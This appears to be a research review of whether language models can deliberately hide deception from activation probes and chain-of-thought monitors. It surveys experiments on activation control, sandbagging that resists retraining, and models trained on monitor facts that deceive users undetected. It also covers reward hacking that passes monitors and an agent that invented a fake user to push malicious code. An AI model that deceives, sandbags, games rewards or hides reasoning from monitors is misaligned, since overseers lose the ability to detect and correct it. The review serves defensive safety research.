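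Exploration hacking is easier than hiding internals because the model only has to choose its answers, not control its activations. The planning would still leave traces in the activations, though, so evading an internal monitor as well would require the abilities needed for deliberate concealment.

To test the last component, the researchers trained models to underperform on selected tasks in biosecurity and AI research. These models resisted further reinforcement learning meant to recover their abilities, while still performing well on related tasks. Monitoring either their reasoning or their actions detected them, and training on ordinary examples of good work quickly restored their performance. The result shows that such a strategy can withstand reinforcement learning, but not that a model would adopt it on its own, since the researchers had trained the resistance in.

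Leading models met more of the earlier conditions on their own. When they had enough information about their training, some reasoned explicitly about suppressing their exploration. They did so more often when they found the information in their environment than when the prompt supplied it. Jang and colleagues concluded in April that the models could already reason about such strategies, and that the bottleneck was their tendency to act on them.

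### How likely is the full set?

If the seven conditions for deliberate concealment were independent and each had an 80% chance of holding for some future model, there would be about a 21% chance that all seven held. But they aren't independent, because a more capable model would probably know more about monitors, have more spare capacity and behave more consistently. Control may be an exception, since Kowalski and colleagues found that it did not track model size.

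Published estimates mostly concern deceptive alignment, which would supply the motive and much of the knowledge. In August 2023, Karnofsky considered the training game very likely, deceptive alignment much less likely and gradient hacking less likely still. This was based largely on conversations with Christiano, who put the chance that deceptive alignment would be a major issue by default below 50%, at least if people took reasonable care. Karnofsky quotes a rough breakdown from Christiano into four possibilities of 25% each:

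- Deceptive alignment is a major challenge early enough that today's researchers have to deal with it.
- It is a challenge for someone eventually, but too far off to be worth thinking about now.
- It never arises if developers take simple precautions that they already understand.
- It never happens in practice, however careless developers are.

On these figures, even careful developers would have a 50% chance of facing the problem at some point, and careless ones might have a 75% chance.

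One reason for doubt is that deception takes extra reasoning. Karnofsky imagines training an AI to get cookies. An AI that wants cookies can simply pursue them, but a deceptively aligned AI has to reason each time that it wants something else, that humans want it to get cookies, and that humans are still in control. If this takes noticeably more computation, training should discourage deceptive alignment. Karnofsky isn't fully convinced, because an AI that already thinks about its wider situation may need little extra computation.

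Hubinger was more pessimistic in a 2022 talk on deceptive alignment. Hubinger accepted that pressure for fast computation would favour an AI that is actually aligned, but doubted that a training method that applied this pressure strongly could compete. Pressure for simplicity, in contrast, would favour deceptive alignment. The disagreement is therefore partly about which pressure matters more in real training.

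David Wheaton's *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, written when GPT-4 was a typical leading model, is far more optimistic. Wheaton assumes that developers will continue to train models first on large amounts of text and then to follow directions within ethical limits. He identifies four properties that the case for deceptive alignment depends on, starting with goal-directed behaviour. Rohin Shah, who leads work on AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told Rob Wiblin in an interview that there is "no particularly compelling argument" that AIs become deceptive by default, though the idea is plausible enough to justify a lot of work on prevention. Shah noted that attempts at a task in reinforcement learning currently last a week at most, so the natural prediction is that models learn to seek short-term reward, but this could change as tasks get longer.

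Even if deceptive alignment is unlikely, a reward-seeking model could still deliberately conceal its internals if its score depends on a monitor. More recently, in the September 2026 *personal statement on joining the openai board*, Christiano warned that developers train agents to get as much reward as they can, which could motivate them to undermine human control and cover their tracks. Christiano wrote that recent incidents suggested this was "not just a theoretical possibility", and put the risk of losing control of AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three.

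In November, Christiano gave higher figures. He put the risk of takeover over the next year closer to 10% than 1% (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). For the next three years, he called the risk "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). The three-year figure assumes no slowdown, while the September estimates allowed for every outcome, so the difference between them doesn't show that he changed his mind.

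Christiano's 2026 figures don't include an estimate of the chance that models will hide their activations, and a takeover might not require them to. His main example, reported in *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), is a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which a Claude agent posted malicious code and invented a supportive user to win over the project's maintainer. The agent deceived people through its messages and accounts, which required no control over its activations.

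## How much control do current models have over their activations?

Current language models can change their activations on request, but only slightly or coarsely. In the most direct test so far, researchers showed eight open models the scores that safety monitors computed from their activations and asked the models to lower them. None of the models lowered its average score across the monitors. Deliberate concealment requires this kind of control. Models are better at strengthening a signal than at removing one, and some early evidence of control turned out to have a simpler explanation.

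### Neurofeedback for language models

The first experiments used a method from neuroscience called neurofeedback. In one version, a computer scores a person's brain activity and displays a circle that grows as the score rises. The person tries to enlarge the circle without knowing what the score measures, and over many attempts can learn to produce the brain activity that raises it.

Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, adapted the method to models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. They ran sentences about moral and immoral behaviour through a model and measured how far its activations extended along one chosen direction. Each sentence got a label of 1 or 0 depending on the result. The model then saw many labelled sentences in its prompt and had to do one of three things:

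- predict the label of a new sentence
- write a new sentence whose activations would earn a given label
- shift its activations towards a given label while processing a sentence that the researchers had supplied.

Some of the directions came from a probe for morality. Others were principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, ranked from most variation to least.

The researchers measured control with Cohen's d, the difference between the average readings for the two labels divided by the standard deviation of the readings. A d of 1 means that the average reading was one standard deviation higher when the model was attempting label 1 than when it was attempting label 0.

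Models could predict the labels and shift their activations to some extent. They did best on the morality direction, and better on high-variance principal components than on low-variance ones. Control was greater in deeper layers and larger models. Ji-An and colleagues concluded that models can monitor and control only a small part of what their activations represent.

When models wrote their own sentences, the effects were large, but this is weak evidence of activation control, because a model that writes a kind sentence will have the activations that go with kind sentences. Supplied sentences are a harder test, because the model can't change its activations by choosing what to write. With supplied sentences, the effect was much smaller, and close to zero in early layers.

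### Thinking of one thing while writing another

In a simpler task, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic asked Claude models to copy a sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about an unrelated word such as "aquariums" (*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, 2026). To find a direction for each word, Lindsey recorded the model's activations on a prompt about that word. Lindsey then measured how closely the model's activations aligned with that direction while it copied the sentence.

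Every model represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to. Even when told not to, most still represented it somewhat above the baseline, much as people who try not to think of a white bear tend to think of one. Offering a reward for thinking about the word worked about as well as a direct instruction. Prompts that only mentioned the word in a positive or negative phrase had a much weaker effect or none, so the word's presence in the prompt can't explain the whole difference.

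In older Claude models, the word's representation lasted until the final layer, where it could make the model more likely to say the word, but in newer models such as Opus 4.1, it had faded by then.

Lindsey suggests that because models often have to write about a topic someone has named, they may have learned to mark that topic as worth attending to. Parts of the network that pass on information from earlier text would then carry the topic forward, even when the model is writing something else. Lindsey notes that this kind of control may not require any awareness of internal states.

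Replications on open models found the same effect in models with as few as 0.3 billion parameters, which supports the idea of a simple mechanism. One replication also showed that what a model is told to think about can affect what it writes. When asked to think about a word while copying a sentence, Gemma 3 27B failed to copy the sentence exactly in 28% of attempts, usually because it included the word in the sentence.

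### The pattern-matching objection

*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki et al., 2026) argues that the models in the first neurofeedback experiment might have succeeded without using any information about their activations. Any reader of the labelled examples could see that the sentences with label 1 were kinder, and a model that continued this pattern would produce the right activations as a side effect.

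Supplying the sentence doesn't fully remove this problem. A model that has noticed the pattern may still plan to write something kind, and its activations may reflect that plan even though the researchers replaced its words. Lindsey raises the same concern about the experiment and says the copying test has a similar weakness, though that test's prompt makes clear that the model doesn't have to write about the word.

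Aoki and colleagues therefore wanted a test that required privileged access, meaning that the model can get the relevant information from its internal states but an observer who reads only the conversation can't reliably work it out. They asked a model to repeat the same sentence for 50 turns and to maximise a score between 0 and 100, shown after each turn. A probe for sentiment, morality or truthfulness supplied the score, but the prompt did not mention the probe.

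A model that repeats a sentence on the next turn could in principle process it differently, because the activations for each token also depend on everything earlier in the conversation, including the scores.

The researchers compared sessions with three kinds of feedback: a score that rose with the probe's reading, a score that fell as the reading rose, and a random score. A model that can control the reading should end with higher readings in the first kind of session than in the second. On the sentiment data, readings at the middle layer drifted upwards under all three kinds of feedback, so a rise alone was not evidence of control.

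Of 120 comparisons, 45 showed a statistically significant difference in the right direction. The comparisons covered four models, three datasets, five layers and two outcome measures, which were the probe's reading and the model's own classification of the sentence. Chance is unlikely to explain this result, since a 5% threshold would produce only about six significant differences if there were no effect. But every effect was small, with a d below 0.5. More than half of the significant differences came from the sentiment dataset, and Qwen3-8B alone accounted for 19.

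Aoki and colleagues concluded that the models had not shown reliable control, but acknowledged that failing the test doesn't prove a model lacks the ability. The test was also harder than the earlier one because the model got only a number and had to discover by trial and error what changed it.

### Separating the writer from the subject

These results fit the pattern-matching objection, but they don't show that pattern-matching explained the earlier success. In October 2026, Baldelli and colleagues tested whether it did by having one model write the sentences and taking the activations from another, the subject.

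Five open models played both writer and subject in every combination, including each model paired with itself. On each of 20 turns, the writer produced a sentence of 10 to 20 words. The researchers ran the conversation through the subject, computed a score from its activations on the new sentence, and showed the score to the writer. The writer tried to make the score as high or as low as possible. If a model can use access to its own activations to choose sentences, it should move its own score further than another equally skilled model can.

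The team used 42 scores, most of them designed to be hard to guess from the text. Only six came from probes for familiar concepts (sentiment, morality and truthfulness). Twelve measured directions drawn from groups of principal components. Another twelve used the part of the activations that a separate language model could not reconstruct from the words. The last twelve described the path of the activations from one token to the next, such as how sharply it turns. The team scaled every score so that a typical sentence got 50, and 98% of reference sentences fell within a range of 100 points. They also ran a matching version of each session with random scores.

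To work out how far an outsider would move a score, the researchers fitted a simple formula to the pairs of different models:

effect ≈ m + a + b,

where m is the average effect, a is how skilled the writer is compared with other writers, and b is how easily the subject's scores move compared with those of other subjects. Suppose the average effect is 5 points, a model's skill as a writer adds 8, and its scores move 2 points more easily than most. The formula then predicts that it will move its own score by 15 points. Only an effect above 15 would suggest that it chose its sentences by using its own activations.

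Gemma-4-31B moved its own scores by 24 points and Qwen3.5-27B by 11, while the other three models moved theirs by at most one point. However, Gemma's and Qwen's sentences moved other models' scores by similar amounts, and no model significantly exceeded its prediction. Sentences by Mistral and OLMo, two of the weaker writers, didn't move Gemma's or Qwen's scores at all. If Gemma and Qwen had been changing how they processed each sentence, their scores should have moved regardless of which model wrote it. At least part of their success therefore came from learning from the feedback which sentences score well, as Aoki and colleagues had suspected.

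### What remained when the sentence was fixed

In a second experiment, the researchers inserted the same sentence as the model's reply on each of 30 turns, so the model could change its score only by processing that sentence differently. They tested ten models with 9 to 32 billion parameters on 40 sentences.

Readings can drift for reasons unrelated to control, so the team measured how far apart the two instructions pulled them:

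(change when asked to raise the score) − (change when asked to lower it).

Each change is relative to sessions with random scores. If a model's reading rises by 1 point when it should rise and falls by 0.8 when it should fall, the result is 1.8. If it rises by 1 point under both instructions, the result is zero.

Three of the ten models showed control: Qwen3.5-27B at 1.8 points, Qwen3.6-27B at 1.1, and Gemma-4-31B at 0.4. The other seven stayed within 0.2 points of zero. These figures combine both directions, so even the strongest model moved its score by an average of less than one point in the direction it was aiming for. In the two Qwen models, though, the effect appeared within a few turns and lasted for the rest of the session.

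The experiment partly reconciles the earlier studies. Some control exists without help from the text, but far less than experiments with freely written sentences suggest. Aoki and colleagues may have missed it partly because they tested older models. The one model that both teams used, Qwen3-32B, showed little sign of control in either study.

### Could models lower a safety monitor's score?

Baldelli and colleagues then replaced the 42 scores with six monitors they had trained to detect falsehood, deception, negative sentiment, negative emotion, immoral actions and formal style. Some monitors had AUCs as high as 0.97, but the AUCs for deception were only 0.71 to 0.82. They chose sentences that the monitors already flagged, such as a pet seller's false assurance that a breed of dog has no health problems. Eight models repeated these sentences and saw the monitor's score after each turn.

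Seeing the score gave these models an advantage that deployed models would not normally have. In half of the sessions, the prompt also included a description of what the monitor detected and suggestions for how to change the score.

On average across the monitors, no model lowered the score when instructed to. Only Qwen3.5-27B showed any control, about one point, and only by raising the score. Its score was higher under both instructions than in sessions with random feedback, but it rose more when the goal was a high score. Explaining the monitor to the models made them do worse, and asking for a lower score often produced a higher one.

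Letting the models reason before each sentence did not help. The results became much noisier, and no model showed control that lasted across turns, averaged over the monitors. Qwen3.5-27B was ahead by as much as 5 points early in the session and behind from the seventh turn. It did show a lasting effect on the falsehood monitor alone, in sessions without an explanation of the score. The researchers don't count isolated results like this as control, because effects on single monitors went in both directions and rarely lasted.

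Refusals probably don't explain the failure. In a preliminary check on six of the models, another model judged them willing to do the task in 86% of cases.

The monitors' scores for the same sentence drifted by tens of points over a session, whether the feedback was real or random. The length and content of the conversation affected these scores far more than anything a model did on purpose. A developer who set an alarm threshold using short conversations could miss deception in long ones, or get many false alarms, even if no model tried to hide from the monitor.

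### A benchmark for activation control

In August 2026, Kowalski and colleagues turned Lindsey's copying task into a benchmark and ran it on 25 open models with 4 to 744 billion parameters. Each model copied 50 neutral sentences while following instructions about ten everyday concepts, such as bread. The benchmark has six measures:

| Measure | What it tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Engage | Does the concept's signal rise on request? | Yes, though weakly in a few models |
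| Dial rank | Does the signal follow requested levels from 1 to 4? | Yes in most models |
| Temporal control | Does the signal appear in the requested part of the sentence? | Often, most reliably at the end |
| Coverage | Is the signal present on every type of word? | Yes in most models |
| Suppress | Does the signal fall below its level when nobody mentions the concept? | Little or not at all in nearly all models |
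| Layer targeting | Does the signal concentrate at a requested layer? | No |

Most of these measures compare the signal with its normal variation. For example, the engage measure is

d′ = (average signal with the instruction − average without it) / standard deviation without it.

It exceeded 10 in 11 of the 25 models, so in those models the instruction raised the signal far beyond its usual range. Graded control matters because a monitor raises an alarm only when a signal exceeds a threshold. A model that could set a signal's strength might in principle keep it just below that threshold, although nobody has shown a model doing this with a signal it needed for a task.

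The researchers combined the measures into one score. They first converted each result, s, to a value

p = ½ + s/(2D),

where D is the result that would count as full control. For dial rank, which is a correlation with a maximum of 1, D is 1. The overall score is twice the geometric mean of the six p values, minus 1. A model with no control has p = ½ on every measure and scores 0, while full control on every measure would score 1.

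Scores ranged from 0.059 for GPT-OSS 120B to 0.538 for Llama 3.1 8B, with no clear relationship to model size. Llama 3.1 8B was one of the smallest and oldest models tested, while the largest, GLM 5.2, scored 0.271. In most families, newer models scored lower than older ones.

The overall score is a poor guide to whether a model could hide something. A model that could not suppress a signal below baseline or choose a layer, but had full control on the other four measures, would have p values of ½ on those two measures and 1 on the rest. Its overall score would be about 0.59, higher than any model achieved. Gemma 4 31B, the best model at suppression, scored only 0.249 overall.

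Activation control also seems to develop without anyone training for it. Kowalski and colleagues tested published versions of two Olmo models from different stages of training. Scores rose from 0.09–0.23 early in training to about 0.4 in the finished models.

### Why the baseline matters

The team also gave the recorded activations to four kinds of monitor, including probes and natural language autoencoders. Probes usually detected a concept when the model was told to think about it, but most missed it when the model was told not to. With a threshold that flagged 1% of sentences whose prompt gave no instruction, probes flagged between 5% and 21% of sentences where the model was told not to think about the concept. A natural language autoencoder mentioned the concept 32% of the time when the model was told to think about it, and in none of 500 attempts when it was told not to.

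A model doesn't need to represent bread to copy a sentence about a crowded bus. If it follows the instruction not to think about bread, its activations return to roughly where they would have been if nobody had mentioned it. Kowalski and colleagues describe this as hiding from monitors, but the monitor detects little because the activations contain little about bread.

Hiding information that a task needs is a different problem, because the model can't remove that information from its activations. Let C be the concept that the prompt tells the model not to think about, H the activations while it copies the sentence, and Y the copied sentence. The sentence is the same whatever the concept is, so I(C;Y) is zero, and the activations can lose all information about C without affecting the copy. Now let C be whether a customer's product is faulty, and let Y be the answer of a dishonest sales model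 that praises the product only when it is faulty, with H its activations as it answers. The answer reveals C, and by the data processing inequality, H must contain at least as much information about C as Y does. The model can therefore hide the fact only by encoding it in a way that the monitor misses.

The experiment with safety monitors comes closer to this problem but doesn't fully reproduce it. When a model reads a false sentence, it may represent the sentence as false, and it then has to weaken a signal that the text itself produces. But the researchers inserted the sentence, so the model didn't need to know it was false in order to write it.

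Another test did involve information the model needed. Researchers asked two Qwen3 models to deliberately answer questions about dangerous topics wrongly, while answering ordinary questions normally. They also asked the models to keep a deception probe's reading as low as possible. The models still gave deliberately wrong answers in more than 90% of cases, and the probe worked about as well as before. Both models had shown clear control in the copying task, but their ability to think or not think about an irrelevant word did not carry over to this test.

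Models could still use their greater ability to raise signals to make honest answers look deceptive. This could trigger false alarms, and reviewers who see too many of them may stop taking the monitor seriously.

### Do these tests only measure instruction-following?

Critics argue that the benchmark may measure how models keep track of instructions. A model asked to think about bread at level 3 might store something like "side topic: bread, strength: 3" and use it while copying the sentence. The probe would then detect the stored instruction, even if the model were not otherwise adjusting its thoughts.

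To obey an instruction not to think about bread, a model may have to represent "avoid bread", perhaps along a different direction from the ordinary concept of bread. More worryingly, a monitor that detects only the ordinary concept would miss it even though the model still represents it in another form. The return to baseline would then partly reflect which direction the monitor measures.

The mechanism may not matter much for safety. A model has activation control if it can follow an instruction to change its activations while its output stays the same, whatever method it uses. A model with a reason to hide could in principle give itself the same instruction, but none of these experiments shows a model doing so. The researchers asked openly for the change in their prompts, and Kowalski and colleagues point out that anyone monitoring the transcript would notice such a request immediately.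 The experiments measure what models can do on request, and provide little evidence about what they would do for purposes of their own.

### Doubts about introspection

Deliberate concealment also requires a model to read its own activations, and claims that models can do this have met strong criticism. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that evidence of introspection must meet two conditions. The model's report must depend on its internal states in a way that nobody could reproduce from the input alone. The model must also represent something about those states, such as "someone has altered my activations", rather than merely react to them. A program that prints a warning whenever a number gets too large meets the first condition but not the second.

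Singh and colleagues re-examined the neurofeedback task, in which models predicted labels derived from their own activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the unprocessed input predicted the principal-component labels as well as the models did. The researchers also made new labels by training a probe on randomly shuffled moral judgements. These labels still depended on the model's activations but no longer matched any obvious property of the sentences. On these labels, the models' accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the more common label.

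In another of Lindsey's experiments, researchers add the activation pattern for a concept to a model and ask whether it notices an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best conditions. Singh and colleagues added cases in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with the concept, but nothing was added directly to its activations. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported an injected thought in these cases too. Even when the models could also answer that someone had manipulated the prompt, they couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of manipulation apart. The models may have detected only that something was unusual.

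This criticism weakens the case that models can read their activations more than the case that they can change them. Neither Lindsey's thinking test nor the small effect that Baldelli and colleagues found with fixed sentences depends on introspection. But if models can't read their own states well, a model that tried to hide would have no good way to check its progress. The experiment with safety monitors let models check by showing them their scores, but the models still failed to lower those scores.

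Singh and colleagues leave open the possibility that models can introspect. They could not run their tests on the Claude models Lindsey used, and they think training could probably teach models to distinguish the two kinds of interference.

### Do the results apply to frontier models?

Most of this evidence comes from open models that are much weaker than the best commercial ones. Baldelli and colleagues tested no models with more than 32 billion parameters. The benchmark included far larger models, but no closed ones. Lindsey tested commercial models, but the newest was Opus 4.1, which is several generations old.

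Existing results are also a poor basis for predicting how control will change as models improve. Ji-An and colleagues found more control in larger models, while the benchmark showed no relationship with size. In the fixed-sentence test, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-31B showed control but smaller models from the same families did not, so size may matter within a family. Yet Qwen3-32B, which is larger than both, showed none.

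The tests even disagree about which models have the most control. Six models took both the benchmark and the fixed-sentence test:

| Model | Benchmark score (0 to 1) | Fixed-sentence control (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.456 | within 0.2 of zero |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.402 | within 0.2 of zero |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.249 | 0.4 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.175 | within 0.2 of zero |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.136 | 1.1 |
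| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.072 | within 0.2 of zero |

The two models with the highest benchmark scores showed no control in the fixed-sentence test, and the model that showed the most control in that test had the second-lowest benchmark score. Six models are too few to establish a pattern, but the tests appear to measure different abilities. The benchmark requires a model to hold a named concept in mind, while the fixed-sentence test requires it to discover from a number how to process a sentence differently. A low score on one test is therefore weak evidence that a model would fail the other.

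All these figures are also lower bounds on what the tested models could do. Kowalski and colleagues did not search for the most effective prompts or train any model to control its activations, and they expect that a model with such training could do much better. Like Baldelli and colleagues, they recommend measuring activation control again in each new generation of models.

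## Can the two routes combine, and can they be told apart?

Current models have little deliberate control over their activations, but training might strengthen that control if it rewarded their first attempts to hide. The closest experiment so far concerns written reasoning, not activations. Haskins, Chughtai and Engels (2026) taught models that a monitor was reading their chain of thought. The models then deceived users undetected far more often, although nothing had rewarded them for evading the monitor. When the researchers added reinforcement learning that penalized models for triggering the monitor, models that knew about it learned to evade it faster than models that didn't know.

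### Teaching models about a monitor

The researchers used synthetic document fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on invented documents so that it absorbs their claims. They first trained each model on documents that taught it to hide known product defects from users. They then trained two versions of each resulting model on the same number of additional documents. The control got more documents of the same kind, while the monitor-aware version got documents about a monitor that flags signs of this deception in the chain of thought and about the shutdown that follows detection. None of the documents contained an example of a chain of thought.

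Undetected deception increased in all eight models. In gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, it rose from 3.1% to 50.9% of the scenarios that involved a defect.

Across all scenarios, including those without a defect, the monitor-aware version deceived users in 37.7%, compared with 46.4% for the control. But the monitor caught only 32% of the monitor-aware version's deception, compared with 96% of the control's.

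The monitor-aware version's reasoning probably still helped it deceive users. When the researchers switched reasoning off, the two versions deceived users at rates of 10.5% and 16.6%. If the monitor-aware version had simply stopped using its chain of thought, its undetected deception should not have exceeded 16.6%, but with reasoning on it reached 25.7% of all scenarios. An AI judge also assessed whether each chain of thought could have come from a scenario without a defect. It ruled this out for 93.8% of the control's reasoning but only 38.4% of the monitor-aware version's.

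The effect was smaller in a harder task, where the model had to work out a complete command for stealing login credentials. On the turns when gpt-oss-120b stole credentials, detection fell by 7.4%, compared with 22.5% on other turns. Reasoning that a model needs for the task seems to be harder to leave out.

### Control over written reasoning

Models with more control over their chain of thought evaded the monitor more successfully. Haskins and colleagues measured this control by giving models instructions about how to reason, such as using only the third person. Across the eight models, the correlation between control and the drop in detection was 0.80. Excluding instructions that affect only individual characters, such as changes of case, raised it to 0.90. These estimates are rough because there were only eight models. By the standard formula, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation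 of 0.80 runs from about 0.22 to 0.96.

The correlation doesn't show that control itself caused the difference, since models with more control may differ in other ways. Yong, Arnav and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* by increasing control directly. They fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b, a smaller model from the same family, on mathematical reasoning rewritten in the voices of different characters. None of the training examples involved a monitor. The model then had to complete a hidden side task alongside its main task while a monitor read its reasoning.

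The researchers scored monitorability as the true positive rate multiplied by the true negative rate, which is the share of good cases the monitor leaves unflagged. The original model scored 0.94. The fine-tuned model scored 0.68 without an instruction to hide and 0.22 with one. They had set the monitor's threshold for a false positive rate of 5%. If the true negative rate stayed near 95%, the scores correspond to true positive rates of about 99%, 72% and 23%.

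This is better evidence that control matters than a correlation across eight models. It also shows that reasoning can become less informative even when training includes no monitor and the model isn't told to hide anything. As in the credentials task, the loss was smaller when the model needed to reason to solve the task. The fine-tuned model scored 0.07 below the original on physics side tasks that required a chain of thought, and 0.16 below on those it could solve without one. Instructing the model to reason more transparently reversed much of the loss.

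Most models have had little of this control. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) discusses earlier research which found that models largely fail to follow such instructions in their reasoning, though they readily follow them in their final answers. That may be changing. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) cites Google's report that its Gemini 4 Argon model generally writes out its reasoning but can withhold information when instructed to.

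### How knowledge speeds up selection

Haskins and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train versions of gpt-oss-120b on programming problems with a loophole. A monitor penalised reasoning about rewriting the test cases. On average over five runs of 150 steps, the monitor-aware models learned to hack undetected about 40% faster than the controls.

The controls learned to evade the monitor too, so knowledge wasn't necessary here. But knowledge can supply the first evasive attempts, which training then multiplies. In the illustrative selection model, uncaught deception becomes as common as honesty after

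n = 2 ln(h/u)

updates, where h and u are the initial shares of honest answers and uncaught deception. With h at 90% and u at 1%, n is about 9. Suppose knowledge of the monitor raises u to 10%, so that the monitor misses all of the model's deception from the start. Then n falls to 2 ln 9, or about 4.4. Multiplying u by ten always saves about 4.6 updates, however small u was to begin with.

In the real experiment, both groups had similar rates of undetected hacking at the start, which seems to count against this explanation, but a difference could have been too small to see. In the selection model, an initial share of 0.01% takes about 18 updates to reach parity, and a share of 0.4% takes about 11, which is 40% fewer. Both shares would look close to zero in the first few steps of a training run. Knowledge may also have helped in another way, perhaps by making it easier for the model to reuse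 a successful evasion on other problems. The published results don't separate these possibilities.

Starting conditions help predict the results of full-scale training. In the *Beam Model Technical Report*, predictions based on the model before reinforcement learning correlated at 0.79 with the reward gains that followed.

A model's knowledge matters most when evasion would otherwise be too rare to appear in training. A behaviour that occurs once in a million answers has about a 1% chance of appearing at least once in a run of 12,800. Making it 100 times as common would raise that chance to about 72%.

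Without such help, training can make a rare behaviour rarer. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) describes games in which a familiar tool, a key, usually works but switching to a hammer is sometimes better. Models that tried the hammer often enough learned through reinforcement learning to switch at the right times. When models rarely tried it, training kept rewarding the key and cut the already small probability of choosing the hammer by between a quarter and a half.

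It is unknown whether knowledge would give training the same head start against an activation monitor. It could do so only if some of the model's early attempts succeeded, and the models that Baldelli and colleagues tested on safety monitors showed little sign of success.

### Hiding from a monitor or avoiding a topic?

Haskins and colleagues acknowledge that their models may not have been reasoning about the monitor at all. The models could have combined facts from the documents and concluded that an alarm would lead to shutdown, so they should keep certain thoughts out of the text. Or they could simply have learned to avoid a concept. Because the documents linked signs of deception in the chain of thought with bad consequences, a model might become averse to writing about defects without connecting this to a monitor.

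The control version doesn't rule out this simpler explanation, because its documents made no such link. The correlation with control over reasoning doesn't rule it out either, since a model needs that control to keep a topic out of its reasoning whatever its motive. Another set of documents that describes the same monitor but adds that nobody acts on its alarms might help, because only models that respond to the consequences should then stop hiding.

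A reader of the researchers' post suggests another innocent explanation. In the scenario, the model had instructions not to confirm internal information to outsiders. Once it learned that something external reads its reasoning, it may have followed those instructions in its reasoning too, which would require no hidden goal.

The same reader points out that the study did not examine activations, so it can't show whether the model was still using its information about the defect. The data processing inequality doesn't answer this question, because a model that gives the same reassuring answer with or without a defect need not represent the defect at all. The reader proposes testing the model on other tasks that require the information. A model that has suppressed the information internally should do worse on these tasks than one that only leaves it out of the text.

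Anwar and colleagues reproduced the concealment in gpt-oss-120b and then largely reversed it. Their model explicitly denied the defect in 55.6% of the cases where one existed, and a monitor caught 39.5% of those denials. They then trained it for 700 more steps, rewarding reasoning that is informative about the answer, without a monitor or deception labels. Denials fell to 24.5%, and the monitor caught 93.1% of them. Undetected denials therefore fell from about 34% of these cases to under 2%.

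This training did not target what the model had learned about the monitor, so the result fits a learned habit quite well. It is also compatible with deliberate concealment, because 700 steps of training could have changed the model's plans as well as its habits.

Haskins and colleagues caution that their documents exposed the models to facts about monitoring in a far more concentrated form than ordinary training would. Their monitor was also probably simpler than the best ones in use. They say their results show that models can develop this ability, not that today's models are likely to have it.

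### When a monitor goes quiet

Suppose a monitor used to flag many of a model's answers and now flags almost none. The model may have become honest, training may have selected for opacity, or the model may be hiding on purpose. These explanations predict different results from four checks:

| Check | The model became honest | Training selected for opacity | The model is hiding on purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
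| Fit a new probe after training | It finds little deception | It often finds deception that the old probe misses, unless training worked against probes in general | It may find deception until the model learns about it |
| Compare saved checkpoints | Misbehaviour falls along with alarms | Alarms fall faster than misbehaviour once the monitor influences training | Alarms can fall without any such influence, after the model learns of the monitor |
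| Train a model that doesn't know about the monitor | It is also honest | It is also hard to read | It stays readable |
| Observe the model when it seems unobserved | It stays honest | It misbehaves as before and stays hard to read | It misbehaves more, or stops hiding |

Developers first need to know whether the misbehaviour has stopped, and they can't learn this from the monitor's readings. In *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, Zhou and Tao (2026) trained a small Llama model on programming problems that it could pass by cheating. In each run, they penalised the model using one of two monitors of its written reasoning. They did three runs with each monitor, changing only the random seed. The median reading at the end was zero in all six runs, but hidden tests showed that the share of answers that cheated ranged from 16% to 94% with one monitor and from 9%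 to 93% with the other.

A third monitor, an activation probe, failed because the software read it during training at a different token from the one where the researchers had validated it. The probe had an AUC of 0.775 in validation, but its score was practically zero from the first recorded step of training. The model cheated in more than 95% of its answers in every run, but it had not learned to evade the probe, which had never worked in training.

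A flawed reward can also cause a monitor to miss reward hacking. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, the monitor's biggest failures came from hacks it did not detect. A stronger monitor raised monitorability by only about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. In one task, the model rarely wrote about the bias it was exploiting, so even a stronger monitor had little to find in its reasoning.

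If the model still misbehaves, researchers can fit a new probe on fresh examples labelled by behaviour. Success would show that the information is still readable, but not why the old probe missed it. If selection pressure produced the encoding, it should not change in response to the new probe, as long as that probe is kept out of training. A model that hides deliberately may change its activations again if it learns about the new probe and can control them well enough.

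If the model appears honest, researchers will have few new lies to train a probe on. They would have to ask the model to lie, and a probe trained on those lies might miss lies the model tells without being asked.

Changes in written reasoning can also affect a probe's accuracy. Anwar and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write more informative reasoning, then fitted probes to predict from its activations whether it would answer a harmful request safely. On one benchmark, the average of the probe's accuracy on safe and unsafe answers rose from 71% to 80%. Training that makes reasoning less informative might lower probe accuracy. Running the same text through the model before and after training would show how much of any change comes from how the model encodes text rather than from changes in the text.

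Checkpoints saved during training show when the monitor began raising fewer alarms. Selection for opacity can begin only once the monitor influences training, directly or indirectly. If alarms fell before that, as they did in the first experiment by Haskins and colleagues, something else caused the drop.

A sudden change is not by itself a sign of planning. In three of Zhou and Tao's six runs with reasoning monitors, cheating took over at steps 40, 54 and 96, and in the other three it had not taken over by step 120. Zhou and Tao did not keep the readings from each step, so they could describe the final readings but not how the readings changed over each run.

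Researchers can also teach every checkpoint the same new fact and compare the responses, as in the o3 study of whether models side with their grader. They could tell each checkpoint about a monitor and measure how much its internals change. Results from one model may not apply to another. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the o3 study on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the same effect.

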